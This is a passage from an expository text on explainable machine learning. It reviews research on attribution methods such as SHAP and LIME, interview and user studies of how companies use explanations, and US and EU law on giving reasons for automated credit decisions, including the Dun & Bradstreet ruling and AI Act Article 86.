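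Passing the test can also mean very little. Any tree a bank uses has limited depth, but a tree of depth 30 can have more than a billion end points, and the proof for trees needs more cases than that before an explanation rules anything out. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient, and leave open how much information an explanation carries. They think uninformative explanations can still serve as hints when a developer explores data or looks for bugs, where a wrong hint does little harm. They are concerned with uses where people expect to rely on the explanation.

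They propose sending the explanation with a guarantee about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes a similar argument about SHAP. It shows that people of nearly the same age can have SHAP values for age with opposite signs, so one person's value may be a poor guide to another's. The usual readings of SHAP hold only if the model is stable or simply adds up separate effects. A lender that could promise either property would already have a fairly simple model, so the argument is close to Rudin's. But a model whose output changes slowly everywhere can still have too many inputs for anyone to read.

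### Explanations as statistics

Bordt and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the informativeness paper, think the field has been unclear about what its tools are for. A statistic reduces something complicated, such as the incomes of a million people, to something simple, such as their average. An explanation tool takes a model, sometimes with a population and one person's details, and returns a few numbers. Gradients, SHAP values and counterfactuals are statistics in this sense, and so are error rates and measures of fairness.

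A statistic is useful if people know which question it answers, which Bordt and colleagues call having an interpretation. An error rate has an interpretation because it is the chance that the model is wrong about a new case. A counterfactual has one too, but only for one person. Most feature attribution methods have none, because nobody has made clear what "important" means.

They describe two ways to show that a formula captures an everyday idea. One is to show that separate attempts to define the idea agree, as happened in the 1930s when several definitions of what a machine can compute proved equivalent. Attribution methods disagree, as Krishna and colleagues' experiments show. The other way is to list properties that any good formula must have and prove that only one formula has them. Lundberg and Lee's proof for SHAP has this form, but it is only as convincing as the properties. Lundberg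 and Lee required the contributions to add up to the model's output, which is one of the properties that Bilodeau and colleagues blame for misleading people about what would happen if an input changed.

People misread even statistics that have a clear meaning, such as the $p$-value. A $p$-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect, but people often take it for the probability that there is no real effect. Suppose that scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right, and that their tests detect 80% of real effects. At the usual threshold of 5%, they get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positive results are false, not the 5% that the misreading suggests. Bordt and colleagues argue that if trained scientists misread a number with an agreed definition, people will misread explanations that lack one.

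One such misreading they describe is to think that an input with zero attribution has no effect. Another is to treat an explanation of a model as an explanation of the world. Oh and Jin (2026) examine this second misreading in science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They argue that a model can predict accurately, and an explanation can describe the model correctly, even if the model does not work as the world does. The pneumonia models, for example, correctly predicted fewer deaths among patients with asthma, but asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia.

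A third misreading is to conclude that a model is fair because race has an attribution of zero. Bordt and colleagues advise measuring fairness directly. A lender can find out whether it refuses qualified black applicants more often than qualified white ones by comparing the two refusal rates, and no explanation of a single refusal will answer that question better. Reading an interpretable model will not answer it either, because the rates also depend on who applies. If the rates differ, an explanation may help a developer find out why.

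The advice is sound, and Slack and colleagues' experiment shows what it can prevent, but anyone who follows it still has to choose a measure. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica and Northpointe each measured fairness directly and reached opposite conclusions because they counted different things. Unlike people in many disputes over SHAP values, both sides could say exactly what they had counted, so a court or a parliament could decide which measure mattered.

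*No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) also calls explainable AI an applied statistical problem, and traces its foundations to statisticians who worked decades before the name existed. Bordt and colleagues, who are more concerned with research practice than with history, want authors to state the question a tool answers. They doubt that any single number could capture something as broad as "trust", which the LIME paper had set out to support. They also don't expect benchmarks to give a tool a meaning. People don't choose between the mean and the median by scoring them on a collection of datasets, because they already know what each one measures.

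### The comparison with robust statistics

Hampel treated an estimator as a function that takes a whole distribution and returns a number. Bordt and colleagues replaced the distribution with a model. Hampel then changed the input slightly to see how far the result moved, and the same test can be applied to a model. Adding the ripple of 0.04 points to the falling line changes the gradient at £30,000 from −2 to +2. A ripple of the same height but ten times as frequent would change it to +38, so the gradient is as sensitive to small changes as the mean is.

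SHAP values are much less sensitive to small changes in the model. They come from averages of the model's outputs, so changing those outputs by up to 0.04 points can change a SHAP value by at most 0.08. Large changes to the outputs for cases that never occur can still change SHAP values a lot, much as a few extreme observations can shift a mean. In robust statistics, bad data usually come from accidents such as typing errors, whereas a company can choose how its model treats cases that never occur.

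Huber and Hampel also knew what they wanted to estimate. They could compare the mean, the median and Huber's estimate because all three estimate the centre of the same distribution. Attribution methods have no agreed target, so an attribution may be stable without measuring what the user needs to know. In the table of rising, falling and flat models, the SHAP value is zero for all three and barely responds to small changes in any of them, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to ask for a raise.

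### Explanations for the people who receive them

The main alternative to the statistical view is that a model's explanations should resemble the ones people give for their own behaviour. Users could then understand a model and work with it much as they would with a colleague. Human-centred researchers therefore argue that designers should start from who will use an explanation and what they need to know. Miller's survey of how people explain things to one another supports them.

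Bordt and colleagues call the likeness between human and algorithmic explanations superficial, and expect most explanation tools to be useful mainly to experts. They make an exception for counterfactuals, which people can use without special training. They also agree with the human-centred side that research should begin with questions people actually have.

Even in Krishna and colleagues' study, where most participants had used such tools at work, people often chose between explanations by reputation or intuition. A correct interpretation helps only if readers arrive at it, and testing whether they do requires experiments with people, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had argued. The statistical view also creates a problem for accountability. If only a data scientist can read an explanation safely, Aisha needs a data scientist's help before she can use it to question the bank.

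Asking people what they find helpful also has a weakness, because the heatmaps of random networks looked convincing too. User studies can establish which question people want answered and whether they understand the answer, but not whether the answer is true of the model. The husky experiment needed both a user study and a test of the model. The students were asked whether they trusted the model, which no statistic can settle. Most of them changed their minds because of the answer to a narrower question, whether the model was using the snow. Anyone with access to the model could have tested that by giving it a picture of a husky on grass.

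## 2018 to 2026: How companies use explanations

Companies can test the models they build whenever they like, and by 2017 consultants were recommending explanation tools to them. *Interpretability* (2017), a report for businesses by the New York research firm Fast Forward Labs, said that interpretable models would win customers' trust, satisfy regulators, let staff explain decisions and help developers find mistakes. One of its examples was Credit Karma, an app that lets people find out by trial and error what would improve their credit score. Fast Forward Labs also built a prototype that used LIME to explain why particular customers were likely to leave a company.

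The report overstated its case on regulation. It said regulated companies must show that a model can never behave in a dangerous or discriminatory way, and that only an interpretable model makes this possible. A model simple enough to read might support such a guarantee, but LIME cannot, because it describes a model only near one case.

Paco Nathan was more cautious in a 2019 column for the software company Domino Data Lab. He urged data science teams to use LIME, SHAP and similar tools, but warned them not to regard interpretability as a "robust technological capability". He had seen calls for explainable models in nearly every executive's slides at recent industry conferences. The same executives often wanted models quickly, which favours complicated ones, because finding a simple model that predicts equally well takes time. Nathan also thought teams use most tools too late, to explain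 the finished model, although much can go wrong earlier, when a company collects and labels its data. He recommended Koh and Liang's influence functions as a first step back towards the data.

### Who sees the explanations

Opinions like these don't show what companies did. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain cases. The other 30 or so, from companies and non-profits, described how organisations had used the tools.

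The most common tool was feature attribution, usually with Shapley values, and the most common readers were the engineers who had built the model. Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses in a table. Five were for engineers and three for other staff, such as loan officers and content moderators. None was for the person whose case the model had assessed. (US lenders must give refused applicants reasons by law, whatever tools their engineers use.)

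One organisation in the study explains credit models for banks. Before a bank starts using a model, its risk analysts review the Shapley values to check that the model relies on the same facts a human would. Customer support staff can also use the values to answer questions, with statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The percentage is an input's share of all the contributions, ignoring their signs. In the earlier loan example, where income contributed +7.5 and debt −22.5, debt would get 75%. Like the −22.5, this figure is a poor guide to the effect of paying off the debt. The organisation hoped to eventually show such explanations directly to customers.

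Engineers benefited more from the tools. A company that detects drivers' facial expressions on video used heatmaps to check its models, and found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so the mouth had predicted raised cheeks well enough in training. To detect drowsiness, the company switched to separate networks that recognise signs such as closed eyes and yawns, and a simple model that combines their outputs. But the engineers could review heatmaps for only one video at a time, and knew of no sensible way to combine those from 100 million frames.

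The organisations gave several reasons for keeping explanations internal. Some kinds take too long to compute while a customer waits, and others could reveal private training data or help someone copy the model. Many organisations also judged an explanation good if it matched what a specialist, such as a loan officer, would have said. The credit organisation found that LIME gave explanations that did not match human intuition. LIME may well have been wrong in those cases, but a surprising explanation can also be a correct account of a faulty model, and a company that relies on specialists' judgement could wrongly reject it.

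Most of the organisations that had used the tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. They probably took more interest in explanation than most companies, so the study is likely to overstate how much companies in general were doing.

### An insurer finds the same drivers every time

Over half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding the training examples behind a prediction, but only one had deployed them. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most affected their premiums. The Hessian calculation took too long to run while a customer waited. When the insurer ran it anyway, many of the drivers it returned were outliers who appeared for every customer.

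The formula makes this likely. An influence score multiplies a gradient for the customer by a gradient for the past driver, and the past driver's gradient is the same whoever the customer is. Leave the Hessian aside and suppose that the customer's gradient has length 1. A past driver with a similar record might have a gradient of length 1 that points almost the same way, with an agreement of 0.9 out of 1. An anomalous driver, whose claims the model predicts very badly, might have a gradient of length 20 and an agreement of only 0.1. The scores are then

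$$1 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 \times 20 \times 0.1 = 2,$$

so the anomalous driver comes first for this customer, and for most others too.

Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the method might be more useful for detecting outliers than for providing explanations to customers. Cook had developed his distance measure for a similar purpose.

### Explaining a model to colleagues

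For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, including banks, healthcare firms and social media companies. They found that colleagues largely worked out interpretability among themselves. Data scientists and engineers build the model. Doctors, business analysts, product managers and auditors, whom Hong and colleagues call "model breakers", look for faults in it. The people who use the output, such as a bank's sales staff, often work for the same company.

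Much of this work needs no explanation tool. One data scientist began projects by asking the client's staff what they thought drove the outcome, before any model existed. In heavily regulated industries, some data scientists and auditors jointly wrote a paper justifying every input. A medical team met about every three weeks to criticise the latest version of its models. People who used the tools were often uneasy about them. One said that LIME gave very different results on each run. The same person found SHAP consistent but would not say that this was good enough.

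Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Gamut*, that data scientists adapt their explanations to the audience and often have to choose between simple and complete explanations.

These discussions can provide a limited kind of accountability. If a compliance officer can question the data scientists and refuse to approve their model, the officer is a forum in Bovens's sense, which includes superiors. But everyone involved works for the bank, and applicants have no say. The sales staff may be the closest thing applicants have to an advocate. One interviewee said that when the bank refused a loan, its sales representatives were often more curious about the reason than the customer was, because they wanted to grant more loans.

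Many of the data scientists also said that persuading others to trust a model often took priority over understanding it themselves. One had spent years winning over the legal, compliance and audit teams at large companies. With their trust, his team had more freedom to choose its models and faced less monitoring. A few people suggested that including any explanation, whatever its content, could reassure colleagues as a sign of "due diligence". Some of that trust may have been deserved, but the interviews cannot settle this because nobody checked whether colleagues who felt reassured would have noticed a fault.

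### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues used 1994 US census data to train models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Before training, they added errors of kinds that data scientists had told them were common. For example, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if somebody had filled in missing values carelessly. The models then predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds.

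Kaur and colleagues had eleven people with machine-learning experience at a large technology company examine the data and a model. Six had a model made of readable curves, like the later pneumonia model, and five had boosted trees explained with SHAP. The researchers gave participants credit for any sign of suspicion.

| Problem | People who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit today's incomes | 10 of 11 |
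| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns with the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary grouping of working hours | 3 of 11 |
| One kind of employer under three names | 1 of 11 |

Noticing the two problems that most participants caught took general knowledge more than a close look at the charts. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

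Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but rated it just as ready for use and were no more likely to mention a suspicion. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in the chart for a single prediction meant.

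People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Participants given the readable curves also did better than those given SHAP, and were less confident in the model when the labels were rearranged. This gives some support to Rudin's preference for interpretable models. People missed a great deal with these tools, but the study had no group without charts, so it doesn't show that they would have noticed more without them.

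### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

To test readable models on users, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked laypeople to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

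People who could see the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed that model's. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better by accepting its predictions.

The most important test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-input model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. Participants had to notice this and choose a lower price than the model did. The table shows whether seeing the coefficients made them worse at correcting the prediction.

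| Experiment | Participants | Did seeing the coefficients make correction worse? |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | Yes |
| Prices divided by ten | 750 | Yes |
| People estimate the price before they see the model | 999 | No clear effect |
| New York prices again, no warning | 397 | Yes |
| The same, with a warning that the apartment is unusual | 403 | No clear effect |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the coefficients gave them too much to look at. The effect of the warning supports this and suggests an easy remedy, since software can flag unusual cases automatically. A lender could also have its loan officers record their own judgement before they see the model's score.

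The participants received the same small payment however well they did, and a loan officer who could lose their job might take more care. Even so, the experiments show a difference between using a model and studying it. Seeing the coefficients made it harder for participants to price one apartment after another, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartment to invent because the coefficients showed them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms.

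### Reasons make bad advice more convincing

Supporters of explanation often cited experiments in which people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone would have done better than the people it advised. For example, when Lai and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time without help and 75% with it, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will look like a benefit.

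Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words behind the answer or, for the exam questions, gave reasons in ordinary sentences.

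People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations added no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. They made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong. For a question with two possible answers, suppose that the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and that explanations raise acceptance by $r$ percentage points when it is right and by $w$ points when it is wrong. The accuracy of the joint decisions then changes by

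$$a\,r - (1-a)\,w.$$

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a 2-point rise in how often people accept its good advice is exactly offset by an 8-point rise in how often they accept its bad advice. Their average accuracy would not change, even though they would be much more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

In a pilot study with beer reviews, this effect was weaker when the highlights also showed the words that counted against the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues then tried showing both kinds of words only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve the final decisions either.

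These results do not contradict the husky experiment, in which students were looking for a fault in a model. Bansal and colleagues' participants instead had to decide one case at a time, as loan officers and doctors usually do.

### Newsrooms in 2026

Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the *LA Times* and *Der Spiegel*. Seven of the organisations recommended articles based on a reader's interests. None said it used explanation algorithms, although one product team member thought the engineers "probably use everything". Engineers mostly looked for faults by hand, for example by picking a few readers and checking what the system had recommended to them.

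Three organisations had internal dashboards that helped editors question the system. At one, editors objected when the system paired an article about arson attacks at a New York synagogue with one about Holocaust Memorial Day. An employee at another organisation used a dashboard to show colleagues that the system was not doing what they had asked for. In both cases, editors could see the recommendations, knew what they wanted and had the authority to demand a change, so Shapley values were not required.

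Few organisations offered readers any explanation. One employee said newsrooms feared complaints and saw no reason to "poke the bear". Another doubted that readers were interested, because only one person, a student, had asked about the system in its first year. That is weak evidence, since readers who do not know how a system chooses articles have little reason to ask about it.

In 2026, explanations in this industry still went mainly to staff, as Bhatt and colleagues had found seven years earlier. A poor news recommendation does much less harm than a wrongly refused mortgage, so the interviews are weak evidence of current practice at banks or hospitals. The advice to companies has changed more than their practice. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) tell designers to ask first who needs an explanation, and they recommend counterfactuals for patients and customers.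 They still regard methods that trace a network's internal workings as tools for developers.

### Quality control or reassurance

One can read this evidence as a success for internal quality control. The engineers with the cheek detector found a real fault and could retrain the model and check it again. On this view, customers benefit from a better model, so it matters little that they never see the heatmaps.

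Explanations may instead reassure people who would otherwise have checked the model more carefully. Bhatt and colleagues say that explainability sometimes became just a formality, and one scientist told them that senior managers had strongly promoted it. Kaur and colleagues' participants were as ready to deploy a model whose charts made no sense as one whose charts were correct. If a compliance team reduces its monitoring because of such charts, the company may be worse off than with no explanation.

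An engineer may use a chart explaining a model to look for a fault, and a committee at the same company may later take the same chart as a reason to approve the model. The committee is more likely to be misled, because its members usually cannot run the model themselves and may want the project to go ahead.

A company can test how well its reviews catch faults by doing what Kaur and colleagues did. It would plant faults in a copy of the model, give some reviewers the explanation tool and others only the data and error rates, and count how many faults each group finds. An outside auditor would learn more from those counts than from the charts that persuaded the committee.

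## 1974 to 2026: What the law asks of an explanation

Companies that are free to choose mostly show explanations to their own staff, but the law sometimes requires them to explain a decision to the person it affects. Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and the European Union has put similar duties into its data protection law and its AI Act. None of these laws prescribes an explanation method, so the company usually decides how to comply.

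### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it extended the Act to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to give reasons for adverse decisions. A lender that turns down an application or closes an account must give the customer an adverse action notice stating the specific, principal reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

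The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main federal regulator of consumer lending. According to its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the notices help prevent and expose discrimination, because lenders have to explain their decisions. They also help customers improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

But a lender only has to name the factor, not explain how it relates to repaying a loan. An American bank that refused Aisha because of her profession would have to tell her so, but wouldn't have to say why it thinks people in her profession are a bad risk.

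A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers anyone who turns a person down because of a credit report, including landlords and employers. If they used a credit score, they must list the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four, in order of their effect on the score. A lender cannot send this list in place of its own reasons for the denial.

### From attributions to reasons

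A lender has to compute the principal reasons when its model is made of several hundred decision trees, because nobody can find them by reading the trees. It can score each input with a method such as SHAP, discard the inputs that helped the applicant, rank the rest and turn the top few into sentences for the notice. The lender's choice at each step can change the notice.

When a lender explains why its scoring system turned down an applicant, it has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods, both of which look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The commentary also allows other methods that give similar results.

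| Factor | Aisha's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 55 | 25 |
| Recent credit applications | 25 | 35 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Income | 35 | 40 | 5 | 37 | 2 |

Aisha's main reason is her debt under the first method and her short credit history under the second. For a scorecard that adds up points, like this one, SHAP gives the same numbers with a minus sign if the analyst uses the same comparison group. With four factors, only the order of the reasons changes. With 30 factors and room for four reasons, a reason could drop out of the notice altogether. Aisha is 40 points short of the pass mark, and neither method shows her how to gain them.

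The lender also chooses how to group related inputs. If three measures of debt each lower Aisha's score by 12 points, and one measure of credit history lowers it by 20, credit history ranks first. If the lender adds up the three measures of debt, they lower her score by 36 points and debt ranks first.

The wording of Regulation B can determine which version of SHAP a lender should use, a choice that the mathematics leaves open. In the earlier example of a model that uses only income, one version also gives credit to home ownership. A refusal notice based on that version could tell an applicant that not owning a home counted against her, although the model never used that fact and so it was not a factor "actually considered or scored". The version that fills in absent inputs from the whole population avoids this mistake.

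The last step is wording the reason. The CFPB publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, but the nearest one may not be specific enough. The CFPB wrote that "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop probably can't write "purchasing history" either. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had made such cuts for customers who used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

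### Two circulars, both withdrawn

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a model they do not fully understand. A lender that cannot work out its reasons therefore cannot lawfully use the model for such decisions. In Circular 2023-03, it said that if the real reason is not on the checklist, the lender must change the form or tick "other" and write the reason in, even if it will surprise the customer.

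According to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. One of the others was an opinion that existing customers, as well as new applicants, are entitled to notices.

The duty to give reasons survived because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Congress put it in the Act, so the CFPB could not abolish it on its own. The CFPB had described its circulars as policy statements that imposed no legal requirements. Much of Circular 2023-03 quoted Regulation B and its commentary, including a warning against "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed".

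Lenders and applicants lost a public statement of how the regulator would apply old rules to new models. A lender now has less reason to expect the CFPB to act against it over a vague notice, but it could still face action by a state attorney general or another federal agency, or a lawsuit by the applicant.

### A disputed right in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved"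 in such decisions.

In the GDPR, the word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, which mentions a right to obtain one. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. On their reading, a company only has to describe in general how its system works, and it could do this before making any decision.

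Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated from explaining the decision. For example, if a model always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who knows exactly how it works and has Aisha's data can work out why it refused her.

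Opinion gradually moved towards Selbst and Powles's view. Before the EU adopted the AI Act, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reported that the debate seemed to have shifted in favour of a right to explanation. It cited an adviser to the EU's highest court who thought people should be told the reasons for a particular result as well as the method.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The case that brought the question to that court began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose more because of its trade secrets.

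The company had told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which reveals little. Suppose a score is the average of three ratings from 0 to 100, for a person's age, address and sex, so that each counts equally. Ratings of 80, 10 and 30 give a score of 40, and so do ratings of 40, 40 and 40. The address lowered the first score the most, but no rating stands out in the second.

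In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving CK enough information, or at least by not properly justifying why it could not. The company gave her nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that she had received enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

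- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

With this list, CK could have redone the calculation herself. The expert also wanted her to receive the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was true. The Vienna court had reason to suspect that it wasn't, because the information CK had received suggested very good credit, while the actual assessment had led to her being refused.

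The Court of Justice largely ended the dispute over the right to explanation on 27 February 2025, when it held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made. The court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Huang and Grote note that several legal scholars had already derived the right to explanation from the right to contest.

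A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. The complexity of its system does not excuse it from this duty. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

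This falls short of what the expert wanted, since the judges did not require the whole list or give CK the means to check the explanation herself. They did say that she could check her personal data and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the score it had told her about and the one behind the refusal. A company may therefore satisfy the judgment with a short, readable explanation that does not let the recipient reproduce the score.

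The judges ruled that an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to information about other people.

For accountability, this procedure may matter more than the explanation. The company has to open its system to somebody who can judge its claims and order it to act, which is what Bovens meant by a forum. The procedure is also slow, and few people would see it through over a phone contract. More than five years passed between the Austrian federal court's decision and this judgment, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

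### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act contains an explicit right to explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions based on the output of most "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

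Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so the GDPR comes first. Article 86 should matter most when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer reads a score, interviews the applicant and then refuses the loan, the decision may not count as fully automated under the GDPR. The applicant could still ask under Article 86 how much the score affected the decision.

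It is less clear when the right starts. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the new regulation leaves it unchanged. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, still lists 2 August 2026 as the date for every provision without a date of its own. On the wording of the law, Article 86 has therefore applied since that day.

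Article 86 may have little to apply to before December 2027. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Chapter III, Section 1, which does not apply until then. A lender could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" before that date. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The second obstacle is Article 111(2), which exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date of December 2027, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. *Digital Omnibus AI*, an overview by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the cut-off for existing systems moved to the new deadline. Read literally, the exemption covers every credit model in use today, and a bank could keep an unchanged model outside Article 86 indefinitely. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because it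 was meant to spare makers from redesigning products, and explaining a refusal does not require a redesign.

In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case should also apply to Article 86. It says an explanation should help people spot breaches of the law, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities that supervise AI products. BEUC also proposes that companies send explanations without waiting for a request. But a bank seems unlikely to volunteer evidence of its own breaches unless somebody can check what it left out.

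### Which methods fit which duty

The laws ask for different things, so a method that satisfies one may be useless for another.

| Legal demand | What could meet it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | Points lost on a scorecard, or feature attribution that gives nothing to unused inputs | Whether the reasons are good ones |
| A copy of one's data (GDPR, Article 15) | A printout of the record | How the model used the data |
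| Procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR, Article 15) | A plain description of the system, with counterfactuals | A way to check that they are true |
| Human intervention and a chance to contest (GDPR, Article 22) | A reviewer with the power to change the decision, who can rerun the model | Whether the bank's policy is fair |
| Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | A record of how staff used the output, with attribution for the model's part | Anything the staff did not record |

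No explanation algorithm can meet the second demand, and to meet the fourth and fifth, the bank mostly needs good records and staff with authority. None of the five demands requires influence functions. An applicant has no clear right to know which earlier borrowers' data influenced the model, although an auditor may want to know.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to make this kind of matching systematic by rating ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the AI Act might require. SHAP got 5 for including only inputs that influence the output, and LIME got 2. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, got 5 for that property but 1 for stability, so two very similar applicants may receive quite different explanations. The low stability score matters if lenders take up the Court of Justice's suggestion.

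The ratings are judgements that ChatGPT drafted and the researchers revised. The researchers warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. SHAP's score of 5 looks too generous, given the home-ownership example. SHAP also got a 4 for resisting manipulation, although Slack and colleagues had fooled it.

### When the bank writes the explanation

The law usually leaves the explanation to the organisation whose decision is in dispute. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, think this defeats the purpose. (Three of the four later wrote the paper that treats explanations as statistics. The fourth, Michèle Finck, is a legal scholar.)

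They distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations. A company that builds a skin cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want it to work, so the company will look for the most helpful explanation. A bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination have opposing interests. The bank knows she may use the explanation against it and would prefer one that gives her nothing to dispute.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true explanation. If it had one, a bank that sent a different explanation would be lying, and an expert could catch it. The researchers applied four attribution methods to one person's prediction from a boosted-tree model of income with 12 inputs. SHAP gave the first input a large share, while a method based on DiCE ranked the ninth input highest. The methods define "contribution" differently, so neither answer was a mistake.

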